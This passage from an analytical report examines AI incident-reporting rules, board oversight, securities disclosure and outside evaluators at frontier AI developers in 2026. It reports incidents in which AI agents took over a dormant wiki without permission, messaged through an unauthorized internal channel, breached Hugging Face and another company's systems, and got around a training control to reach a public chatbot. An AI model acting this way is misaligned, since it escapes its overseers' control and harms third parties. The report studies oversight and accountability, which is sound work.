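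Under the code, a company must also look for incidents beyond those its own monitoring detects. It reviews police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and makes it easy for users and other companies to report incidents. This might have helped OpenAI in July, since Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had publicly linked the attack to its own models.

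### Stolen weights on 1 March 2027

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, is listed in New York, has signed the EU code, and sells its main model in Europe. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, a security analyst discovers that hackers copied the model's weights to an outside server over the weekend. Nobody has been hurt.

Listed companies must also follow a rule on cybersecurity incidents that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023. They must publicly disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They may not unreasonably delay that decision.

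| Rules | Report required? | Deadline | Deadline if the theft had already caused an injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | No | None | Tuesday, 16 March |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not | None | 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 March |
| EU code | Yes | Saturday, 6 March | Saturday, 6 March |
| SEC | Yes, if material | Four business days after the company decides that it is | The same |

Larkfield would struggle to argue that the theft of its most valuable asset was immaterial. If its executives decide on Thursday, 4 March that the theft is material, the public disclosure is due on Wednesday, 10 March. The disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. It can leave out technical details that would hamper the company's response to the incident, and the US attorney general can permit a delay if disclosure would seriously threaten national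 security or public safety.

Cal OES might therefore learn of the theft from a notice to investors. Larkfield's next internal-use summary might not mention it either, because the theft did not result from the company's own use of the model. Larkfield could still tell Cal OES voluntarily, which would be wise if the model could help someone build a weapon.

The most dangerous handover inside the company is between security and safety staff. The security team knows which files the hackers copied, but the safety team knows whether one of them was a test version of the model without the usual refusals, which would be much more useful to a criminal. If security staff handle the theft entirely under their own incident plan, the safety team may not hear about it until Wednesday. Larkfield's first report to the AI Office might then describe a theft of trade secrets without mentioning that the stolen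 files could include a model without those refusals.

Compliance staff file the initial EU report on Friday, 5 March, a day early because the deadline falls on a Saturday. If the incident stays open, updates are due by 2 April and 30 April. Larkfield cannot get the only copy back, but the code counts an incident as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. If Larkfield does this by 14 May, its final report is due by 13 July.

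The company keeps each document in the file for at least five years from the document's date or the date of the incident, whichever is later. Larkfield could discard a note from 1 March 2027 in March 2032, but it would have to keep a final report dated 13 July 2027 until July 2032. Keeping the whole file until the last retention period ends is simpler and safer.

The safety team also has to reread the model report. Suppose Larkfield had justified releasing the model partly on the grounds that filters on its servers blocked requests for help with hacking. Those filters don't apply to a copy on somebody else's server, so the justification no longer fully holds. Larkfield has to update the report even though the model has not changed.

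### Why lawyers may direct the investigation

Legal privilege protects confidential communications in which a client asks for or receives legal advice. US courts also give some protection to material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to employees' conversations with company lawyers during an internal investigation, but not to the underlying facts. An engineer may therefore be able to keep a conversation with a lawyer confidential, but a court can still ask the engineer what the model did.

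A company has good reasons to put a lawyer in charge of an incident investigation. Employees may speak more openly if a future opponent is less likely to read their answers, and investigators can write down a damaging theory before they know whether it is true. The risk of a lawsuit is real. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face breach and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about its security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November, Bonta sued, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

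The findings are difficult to keep privileged because many people need them. Engineers have to fix the cause, the safety team has to correct the model report, and the AI Office expects a root-cause analysis. Sharing a privileged document outside the company can end its protection. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) that a party who voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government generally cannot withhold them from others.

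Hiring investigators through a law firm doesn't always protect their report from disclosure in a lawsuit. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing it. The judge found that Capital One would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit, and noted that the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

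A company would do better to run two investigations. Engineers and safety staff establish the timeline, the cause and the repairs in a file the company expects to share. Lawyers separately assess what the company might owe and to whom. The retailer Target divided its work this way after its 2013 data breach, and a court later protected most of the lawyers' material from disclosure. This arrangement duplicates some work, and a manager may be tempted to put awkward facts only in the lawyers' file. To prevent that, someone outside the legal department could confirm that the engineers' file contains every fact needed to explain the incident.

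Legal privilege may be narrower in the EU than in the US. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's highest court refused to protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers in a competition investigation, although it does protect communications with independent outside lawyers. If the AI Office takes a similar view, a memo from a US company's general counsel could be privileged in the US but not in the EU.

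OpenAI cooperated with METR's investigation of the July breach but limited what it examined. Mission Local reports that METR and its partner, Redwood Research, covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how effective the relevant safeguards were, how extensive the security failures were, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed them. A lawyer worried about a lawsuit would probably want the same limits. The investigation left open when OpenAI knew enough to act, which is the most relevant question for incident records.

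### What became public in 2026

OpenAI disclosed the July breach itself, but only after Hugging Face had reported the attack. It took much longer to disclose an incident in May, when, according to Mission Local, its agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers later found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their findings on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

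Mission Local notes that California would not have required a report of the wiki incident. Nobody was hurt, and the edits were far from catastrophic. But the incident was evidence, two months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI's agents could act on outside websites without permission. OpenAI promised to publish rules for disclosing misaligned behavior. Those rules could cover such warning signs better than the statutes do.

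OpenAI disclosed the September incident much faster. It published an account on 25 September, five days after the agent reached the chatbot. By then it had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and the pause lasted until 1 October. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running. OpenAI rated the incident as less severe than its earlier ones.

California probably did not require a report on the September incident. The agent got around a control during a training run, so the exclusion for tests of deception would not apply. But reaching a public chatbot through a filtering gap is not obviously deceptive, and it would be hard to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk. In the EU, the incident looks more like a near miss than a serious breach. 北京商报 does not mention a filing with any authority, but that is weak evidence that none was made, because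 California keeps these reports confidential.

Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said that in October their AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. The company accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its program for rewarding people who find security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

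On those facts, none of California's four kinds of incident applied. It is less clear whether the EU code did, because its deadlines cover incidents that a signatory's own model helped cause, and Cathedral's agents may have run on another company's model. The SEC rule for listed companies did not apply, because Anthropic's shares only started trading in November. The most relevant duties may have come from ordinary privacy law. For example, the EU's data protection regulation generally gives companies 72 hours to notify a regulator of a personal data breach that could put people at risk. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic notified any regulators, because such notices are often confidential.

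### What the authorities have said

Cal OES receives incident reports and internal-use summaries through a secure portal. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, members of the public can also use it. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information. Sorting could become a problem if many people use the portal to complain about ordinary chatbot errors.

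The statements from Cal OES described here don't include the number of reports it has received. After the hearing, a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The office's yearly reports on the incidents it has reviewed, which begin in January 2027, may clarify this a little. But a count of zero could mean that no critical safety incident occurred, that companies failed to recognize one, or that they didn't report it.

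The AI Office's public statements have mostly been about its own requests for information. In November, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests that any reports it had received did not give a full count.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law but now wants California to strengthen it. In August, the company asked for the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

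That definition would cover the Hugging Face breach. It would probably not cover the wiki takeover, which involved no confidential information, or the September incident, in which the agent reached a service open to the public. It would also leave out the theft of Larkfield's weights, which resulted from a failure of the company's security and not from anything the model did. Dropping the injury requirement for stolen weights would take a separate amendment, which would be fairly simple to write.

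## What boards oversee and what they are told, October 2025 to November 2026

The EU code expects boards to oversee how companies manage systemic risk, but directors can act on an incident only if somebody tells them about it.

OpenAI's board ran into this problem in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with directors. Altman returned within five days, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss him, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. For example, according to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told directors that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, it turned out that only one had been approved.

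WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concern about the safety of the company's products. That is compatible with Toner's account, since directors who see no danger in a product can still object if they can't find out whether managers followed the safety procedure. Toner could check Altman's statement because somebody had kept track of the approvals and she knew to ask.

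### The terms OpenAI accepted in October 2025

The dispute also set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In October 2025 the business, which a nonprofit controlled, became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

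Two states had a say because the nonprofit was a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, hired independent lawyers and financial advisers to examine the deal and coordinated with Rob Bonta in California, according to Delaware News (2025). They obtained largely the same terms. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

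- The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider investors' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and a contract gives it an effective right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security.
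- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation, but may attend all meetings of its board and committees. The chair receives everything the corporation's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety.
- The foundation must tell Bonta's office in advance about material changes to the committee's authority.

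These terms give the committee much more power than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. When it got its present authority in September 2024, its other members were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

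Kolter's right to information mostly depends on what the corporation's directors receive. If managers do not tell those directors about an incident, he receives no information about it either. The committee he chairs can still ask questions, but a member would first have to suspect that something had happened.

It is also unclear which decisions count as safety decisions. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to move half the chips that run its monitoring software to a new product. If this is a safety decision, the directors must ignore the extra revenue and the committee can refuse the move. Neither rule applies if it is a budget decision. OpenAI has not published the contract that would help settle such cases.

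### How OpenAI's committee has used its powers

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter provided some evidence in May 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

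Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony in its review of whether OpenAI has kept to the terms. It found the delays encouraging but was worried about much else. As of September, the coalition could find no public sign that the foundation had staff to oversee the corporation, though the foundation had hired people to make grants. The foundation also had no chief executive, and all its directors except Kolter were also directors of the corporation. OpenAI had until late October to name a second person who would serve only on the foundation's board, but the two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

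The coalition also compiled a timeline of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorized internal channel since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. No public record shows whether Kolter's committee heard about any of this before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI has since said the committee is overseeing its investigation.

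*Not For Private Gain* rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters. That rating seems too strong for this evidence. A serious incident can follow from an honest mistake, and nobody outside the company knows what the directors considered, or whether anyone raised the question with them.

### Anthropic's trust and the boards of larger companies

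Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It says its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and whose backgrounds include AI safety, national security and public policy. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led California's working group on frontier models, according to Anthropic. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. The number of directors it could elect was to rise gradually, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

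By October 2026 the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). It had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat was empty. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Until the trust filled its last seat, its directors could not outvote the other three, and the chief executive could break a three-to-three tie.

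Anthropic changed the voting rules when it sold shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company now has five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's directors fill a majority of the authorized seats. The seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

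The trust's choice of directors supports that view. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all helped run very large companies, but none is an AI researcher. Narasimhan comes closest to having relevant experience. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, and a drug company's chief executive is presumably used to delaying a product until the safety evidence is good enough.

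The trust also acts slowly. It can replace directors, who can then replace the chief executive, but it cannot stop a release the way OpenAI's committee can. The trustees normally see a Risk Report only after management has decided what to do about it.

Google, Microsoft and Meta have no comparable body and add AI risk to the work of existing board committees. Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees responsible AI. Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee broadly reviews the company's major risks. In 2024 a shareholder proposed adding AI to that committee's charter, and the board opposed the proposal. Meta's Audit and Risk Oversight Committee has a similarly broad role.

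These companies have experienced directors, internal auditors and long-established reporting procedures. But a committee that also reviews the accounts, tax disputes and cybersecurity may have only half an hour a quarter for frontier models. Founders hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, so other shareholders cannot replace directors who pay too little attention.

### What Delaware's courts expect of directors

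Directors of a Delaware corporation can be personally liable if they fail to oversee it. The rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid roughly $250 million after federal and state investigations of its payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a system exists to bring them important information. Shareholders can win by showing that directors made no effort to set up such a system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

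For two decades the rule had little effect. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had known for years that tests had found listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Directors had received some favorable inspection results, but the minutes did not show that they had heard about the listeria tests. Blue Bell argued that it followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The court considered this inadequate for a company whose one main product carried an obvious danger.

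The Boeing case (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. The judge let the suit proceed because no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, the board did not discuss the subject regularly, and managers decided when to raise it. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In the settlement, the company also agreed to add a director with safety expertise.

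In the McDonald's case (2023), a Delaware judge ruled that executives, like directors, have a duty of oversight. The suit accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment. Executives must watch for serious warnings in their own area and report them to those above them. At an AI developer, this duty would presumably apply to a head of research who knew that a model had deceived its developers and did not tell the chief executive or the board.

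These suits rarely succeed, because shareholders have to show that directors acted in bad faith, not just that they were careless or slow. The McDonald's directors escaped liability because they had responded to the warnings, including by changing company policies and hiring consultants. Courts also rarely second-guess directors' decisions about business risks. In 2022 a judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. The committee in charge of cybersecurity had not reported to the board on the subject for more than two years, but the judge found no violation of the law and no bad faith.

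The SolarWinds decision suggests that the new transparency laws may matter more to directors than the small fines imply. Before 2025, AI developers had few specific safety laws to break. Now a board that knowingly lets its company violate its own framework is allowing a violation of California law, which is much closer to the conduct courts have punished.

Even if a suit succeeds, any damages normally go to the company, not to the people its product hurt. The Delaware cases also do not bind courts elsewhere, and Microsoft, for example, is a Washington corporation.

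### What a board's records should contain

Shareholders who suspect a failure of oversight usually begin by asking for the board's minutes and the papers its members received. In 2025 Delaware limited their access to other records, such as emails, so the minutes and papers have become more important. If the minutes do not mention a subject, a court may infer that the directors did not discuss it.

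No court has yet applied these cases to a frontier developer's safety work, so the last column of the table is an estimate of what a judge would look for.

| Subject | What the courts found | Comparable record at an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | No committee for food safety at Blue Bell or for airplane safety at Boeing | A committee charter that covers severe AI risks |
| Schedule | No regular discussion of safety at either company | Dates for safety reports, and a list of events that require a call between meetings |
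| Bad news | Blue Bell's directors received favorable results but not the listeria findings | Failed tests, near misses and staff objections, attached in full |
| Employees' concerns | No route for safety complaints to reach Boeing's board | The quarterly briefings on employee reports that California requires, and what directors did about them |
| Response | McDonald's directors took action after warnings | Decisions with deadlines, and a later note on whether anyone carried them out |

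Suppose the risk committee at Larkfield, the invented developer, meets just before the company releases the model that scored 38% on its hacking test. The secretary could write, "Management gave an update on model safety. Discussion followed." Many company lawyers prefer minutes like this because they contain little that an opponent could use.

A more useful version would read: "The committee received the draft model report and the reviewer's objection. A director asked why 41 of 300 test runs had crashed. The vice president for safety said that a rerun had raised the score from 36% to 38%, and could not rule out that better tools would raise it above 40%. The committee asked for an outside test within three months and a call within one day if any score reached 40%." This takes perhaps ten more minutes to write. It shows that the directors knew how close the model was to the threshold, which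 could embarrass them later, but also that they acted on it.

### What Anthropic's listing added

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Its managers now have several new duties under US securities law. These duties are meant to protect investors, but some also affect safety information.

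A listed company must have disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting important information to the people who decide what to publish. The chief executive and chief financial officer evaluate the controls and certify each quarterly and annual report. They face criminal penalties if they knowingly certify a false report.

In 2021, the SEC fined First American, a US title insurance company, almost $500,000 for poor disclosure controls. The company had made public statements about a security flaw that exposed customers' documents, but its executives did not know that its security staff had found the flaw months earlier and failed to fix it. An AI developer could make the same mistake if an executive described a model as well monitored without knowing that another department had an engineer's note about missing logs.

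Anthropic also needs an audit committee. Because its founders hold a majority of the general votes, it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and may have fewer independent directors than other companies need. But all members of the audit committee must be independent within a year of the listing. The committee hires and oversees the outside accountants and handles complaints about accounting. The rules do not require the committee to look at model tests. Nasdaq also does not require an internal audit function, although the New York Stock Exchange does.

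The largest change is probably liability. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in Anthropic's registration statement, the document it filed with the SEC to sell the shares. They do not have to prove intent to deceive. The directors personally, and the banks that sold the shares, are also liable unless they can show that they investigated reasonably, so the banks' lawyers also had a reason to question what the company wrote about its models. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) notes that the filing mentions "existential risk to humanity".

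### A safety threshold in a share prospectus

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets it if a model could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at twice the usual pace, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The company revised its description of this risk twice in the weeks before the listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), published in a newsletter that credits a bot as co-author, compares the versions.

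| Date in 2026 | What was published |
| --- | --- |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its registration statement and warns that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
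| 9 November | Anthropic dates the system card for its newest model, which it does not consider to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain |
| 10 November | It amends the filing to say that it has met the threshold, based on future models and its overall pace |
| 19 November | Its shares begin trading |

A securities lawyer seems to have made the change of 2 November. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Alphabet could have misled investors by describing security problems as merely possible when it already knew of one. Anthropic's first version had the same weakness, since it presented a late discovery as only a possibility. The SEC usually publishes its correspondence about an offering some weeks afterwards, and those letters may show whether its staff asked for the change.

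The statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But readers cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and the material it had redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

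The filing gives Anthropic's judgment more legal weight than a blog post would. Congress protects many forecasts by listed companies from investors' lawsuits, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even an honest opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A majority of the directors must also sign the registration statement, usually by authorizing somebody to sign for them. The whole board could therefore be liable for the kind of safety judgment that Anthropic's policy leaves largely to two executives.

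This does not show that the judgment is accurate. Anthropic had reasons to lean toward announcing that the threshold had been met, even if the evidence was borderline. The announcement protected the company against a later claim that it had hidden the acceleration. It may also have attracted investors, who could easily read "AI is speeding up our research" as good news.

The announcement reached investors before most people who follow AI safety would have thought to look for it. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Under the policy, the company's plans for the threshold include recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and models. Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications". The securities rules required it to describe the risk truthfully but not to carry out the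 plan.

### How far boards can restrain management

Kolter's testimony, given under oath, is the best evidence that a board can slow a company down. The two formal delays he described are more than most critics expected, but OpenAI has not published when they happened, how long they lasted or whether the models were any safer afterwards. It is also unclear why managers did not push back. They may respect the committee, or it may not yet have asked for anything they strongly opposed. When the board fired Sam Altman in 2023, managers strongly opposed the decision, and the board had to reverse it within a week.

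Asking for a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so directors are more likely to do it and less likely to provoke a revolt when they do. This is a good reason to prefer OpenAI's arrangement, on paper, to Anthropic's trust. Anthropic's directors may have stopped or delayed releases too, but the company has not described any such case.

Timing is a more serious problem for boards than authority. Nineteen days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI's staff linked the suspicious activity to a test. If a safety committee met once a quarter, or about every 91 days, there would be a 21% chance of a scheduled meeting in those 19 days. OpenAI's committee may well meet more often, but even monthly meetings would have had a sizable chance of missing the period. Directors therefore need a rule about which events managers must report to them immediately.

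Expertise is easier to find, since a company can recruit a director like Kolter. But one professor with another job cannot read hundreds of pages about each model and check them against the test logs. The committee needs full-time staff for this who do not work for the managers they are checking. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI must provide the foundation with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Its directors could insist on several full-time analysts for the committee without a new law or Altman's approval.

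## Outside auditors, resident evaluators and employee reports, July to December 2026

Even a safety committee with its own analysts would mostly read records that the company had written about itself. Events in the second half of 2026 made such records look inadequate. Hugging Face caught the July breach before OpenAI did, and outside researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) describes further incidents that became public in September, involving an Australian Medicare site and US government agency websites. METR found Anthropic's private risk report less reassuring about monitoring than the public one.

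Outsiders had tested models for years, but often only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses too much. A model can do serious damage while the company uses it internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would gain work from deeper access, but its argument fits the July breach, which happened during testing and involved an unreleased model.

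Legislators, the White House and the companies responded with outside audits and with evaluators who work inside the companies. California law had included a third check, reports from employees, since January.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois act requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices every year (Edinger 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). This requirement and the state's requirement to have a safety framework both take effect on 1 January 2028. An auditor who started in February 2028 would therefore have little to examine under Illinois law, although most large developers will have followed a framework under California law for two years by then.

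The auditor judges compliance and internal controls, and may read the redacted passages. A company that released a model in 2028 and withdrew it in 2030 would have to keep the audit report until 2035, five years after the withdrawal.

Larkfield, the invented developer, shows what such an audit can find. Its framework required stronger safeguards at a hacking score of 40%, and it released a model that had scored 38%. An auditor would find the test log, the rerun, the reviewer's objection and the chief executive's approval in the file, and would probably conclude, correctly, that Larkfield had followed its framework. If Larkfield had published the first draft, with a score of 36% and no mention of the crashes, an auditor who counted the runs would have noticed that 41 of the 300 were missing. But the auditor would have had no particular reason to discover that better tools raise the score to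 44%, because the framework did not require Larkfield to try them.

An audit's value depends heavily on how independent the auditor is in practice. In financial auditing, the company chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to want to be rehired. Regulators limit conflicts of interest by barring auditors from owning shares in their clients and from selling them certain other services. Few firms yet know how to audit a frontier developer, and some of those that do also want to sell it testing or consulting.

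An auditor's published findings would be more informative if they listed what the auditor examined, what the company withheld and which promises were too vague to check. Readers would learn very little from a statement that the auditor found no material violations.

### What research on compliance reviews adds

Homewood and colleagues considered how to design such audits in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), before any state required them. They expect reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also warn of leaks, costs and harm to a company's reputation, but think practices from other industries can partly reduce these problems.

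Most of the paper is about six practical questions: who conducts the review, what information the reviewer uses, how to assess compliance, what to disclose, how the findings should affect development and release, and when to hold the review. For each question, Homewood and colleagues describe a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. This is useful because a company can choose different levels for different questions. For example, a company that worried more about leaks than about the reviewer's opinion could give the reviewer very broad access and publish only a short summary.

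The paper compares plausible review designs but does not measure how well any of them works, so it can't show how much a review reduces risk. The Illinois act specifies a few of the design choices, including the yearly interval. A yearly review, like a yearly internal audit, could improve the next release but would usually come too late to stop a release that went wrong.

### The White House deadlines

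The White House accord brings outside checks forward by a year, though without legal force. In one of its four commitments, according to Koch, each company promised to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. An auditor compares what a company did with what it promised, while an evaluator tests models and safeguards to find out how dangerous the models are. The wording lets a company hire only one, which would leave a large gap.

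The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire their auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies will choose their auditors a month before they know what standards the auditors might apply, though this may do little harm because contracts can be changed. A signed contract appears to be enough to meet the December deadline, and a first audit report could be a long way off.

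Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their new evaluators to the accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the company's pledge while announcing the arrangement with METR. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI presented its own agreements as a way of fulfilling the accord. If the administration accepts this, either company could end the year without hiring anyone to audit whether it follows its framework.

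### METR's team inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR employees much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the terms. The six have company computers, desks, and access to internal tools and systems. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment.

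Anthropic withholds only a few predefined kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged communications, and details of its models' architecture. It considers a leak of architecture details a real danger because evaluators work with several companies, and it thinks such details seldom matter to a risk assessment. If they do matter, it can share them after explicit internal approval. The contract also separates the six from METR's other staff, including people who work with Anthropic on other projects.

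METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can require redactions in categories the two sides defined in advance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories. METR may publicly state what access and information it received. Readers would have to rely on that statement to learn that Anthropic had removed something important.

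These terms look better for METR than those of its November assessment of research speed, in which, according to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The difference may be small in practice, because Anthropic could still remove much the same evidence if one of the new categories covers facts that would help competitors move faster.

Anthropic's other evaluators are at earlier stages. It sorts evaluators into three levels:

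- At the first, Anthropic chooses the information for a narrow question and must approve publication.
- At the second, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and the evaluators can say publicly whether they think those redactions were justified.
- At the third, where METR is alone so far, evaluators keep similar publication rights and also see how Anthropic trains its models and whether the safeguards work.

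Even a limited outside review takes a lot of work. For a pilot published in July, the biosecurity organization SecureBio received Anthropic's unredacted February report and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. 春夏冬 reports that SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic considered the added risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons very small but not negligible, and the risk from new ones low but quite uncertain.

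### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has moved in the same direction, but less far. It explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Sample contract terms treated the output of unreleased models, and anything an assessor discovered by using them, as confidential. The contract's terms were also confidential, so an assessor might have been unable to tell readers about the restrictions.

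On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea", according to Koch. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, each with its own subject, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

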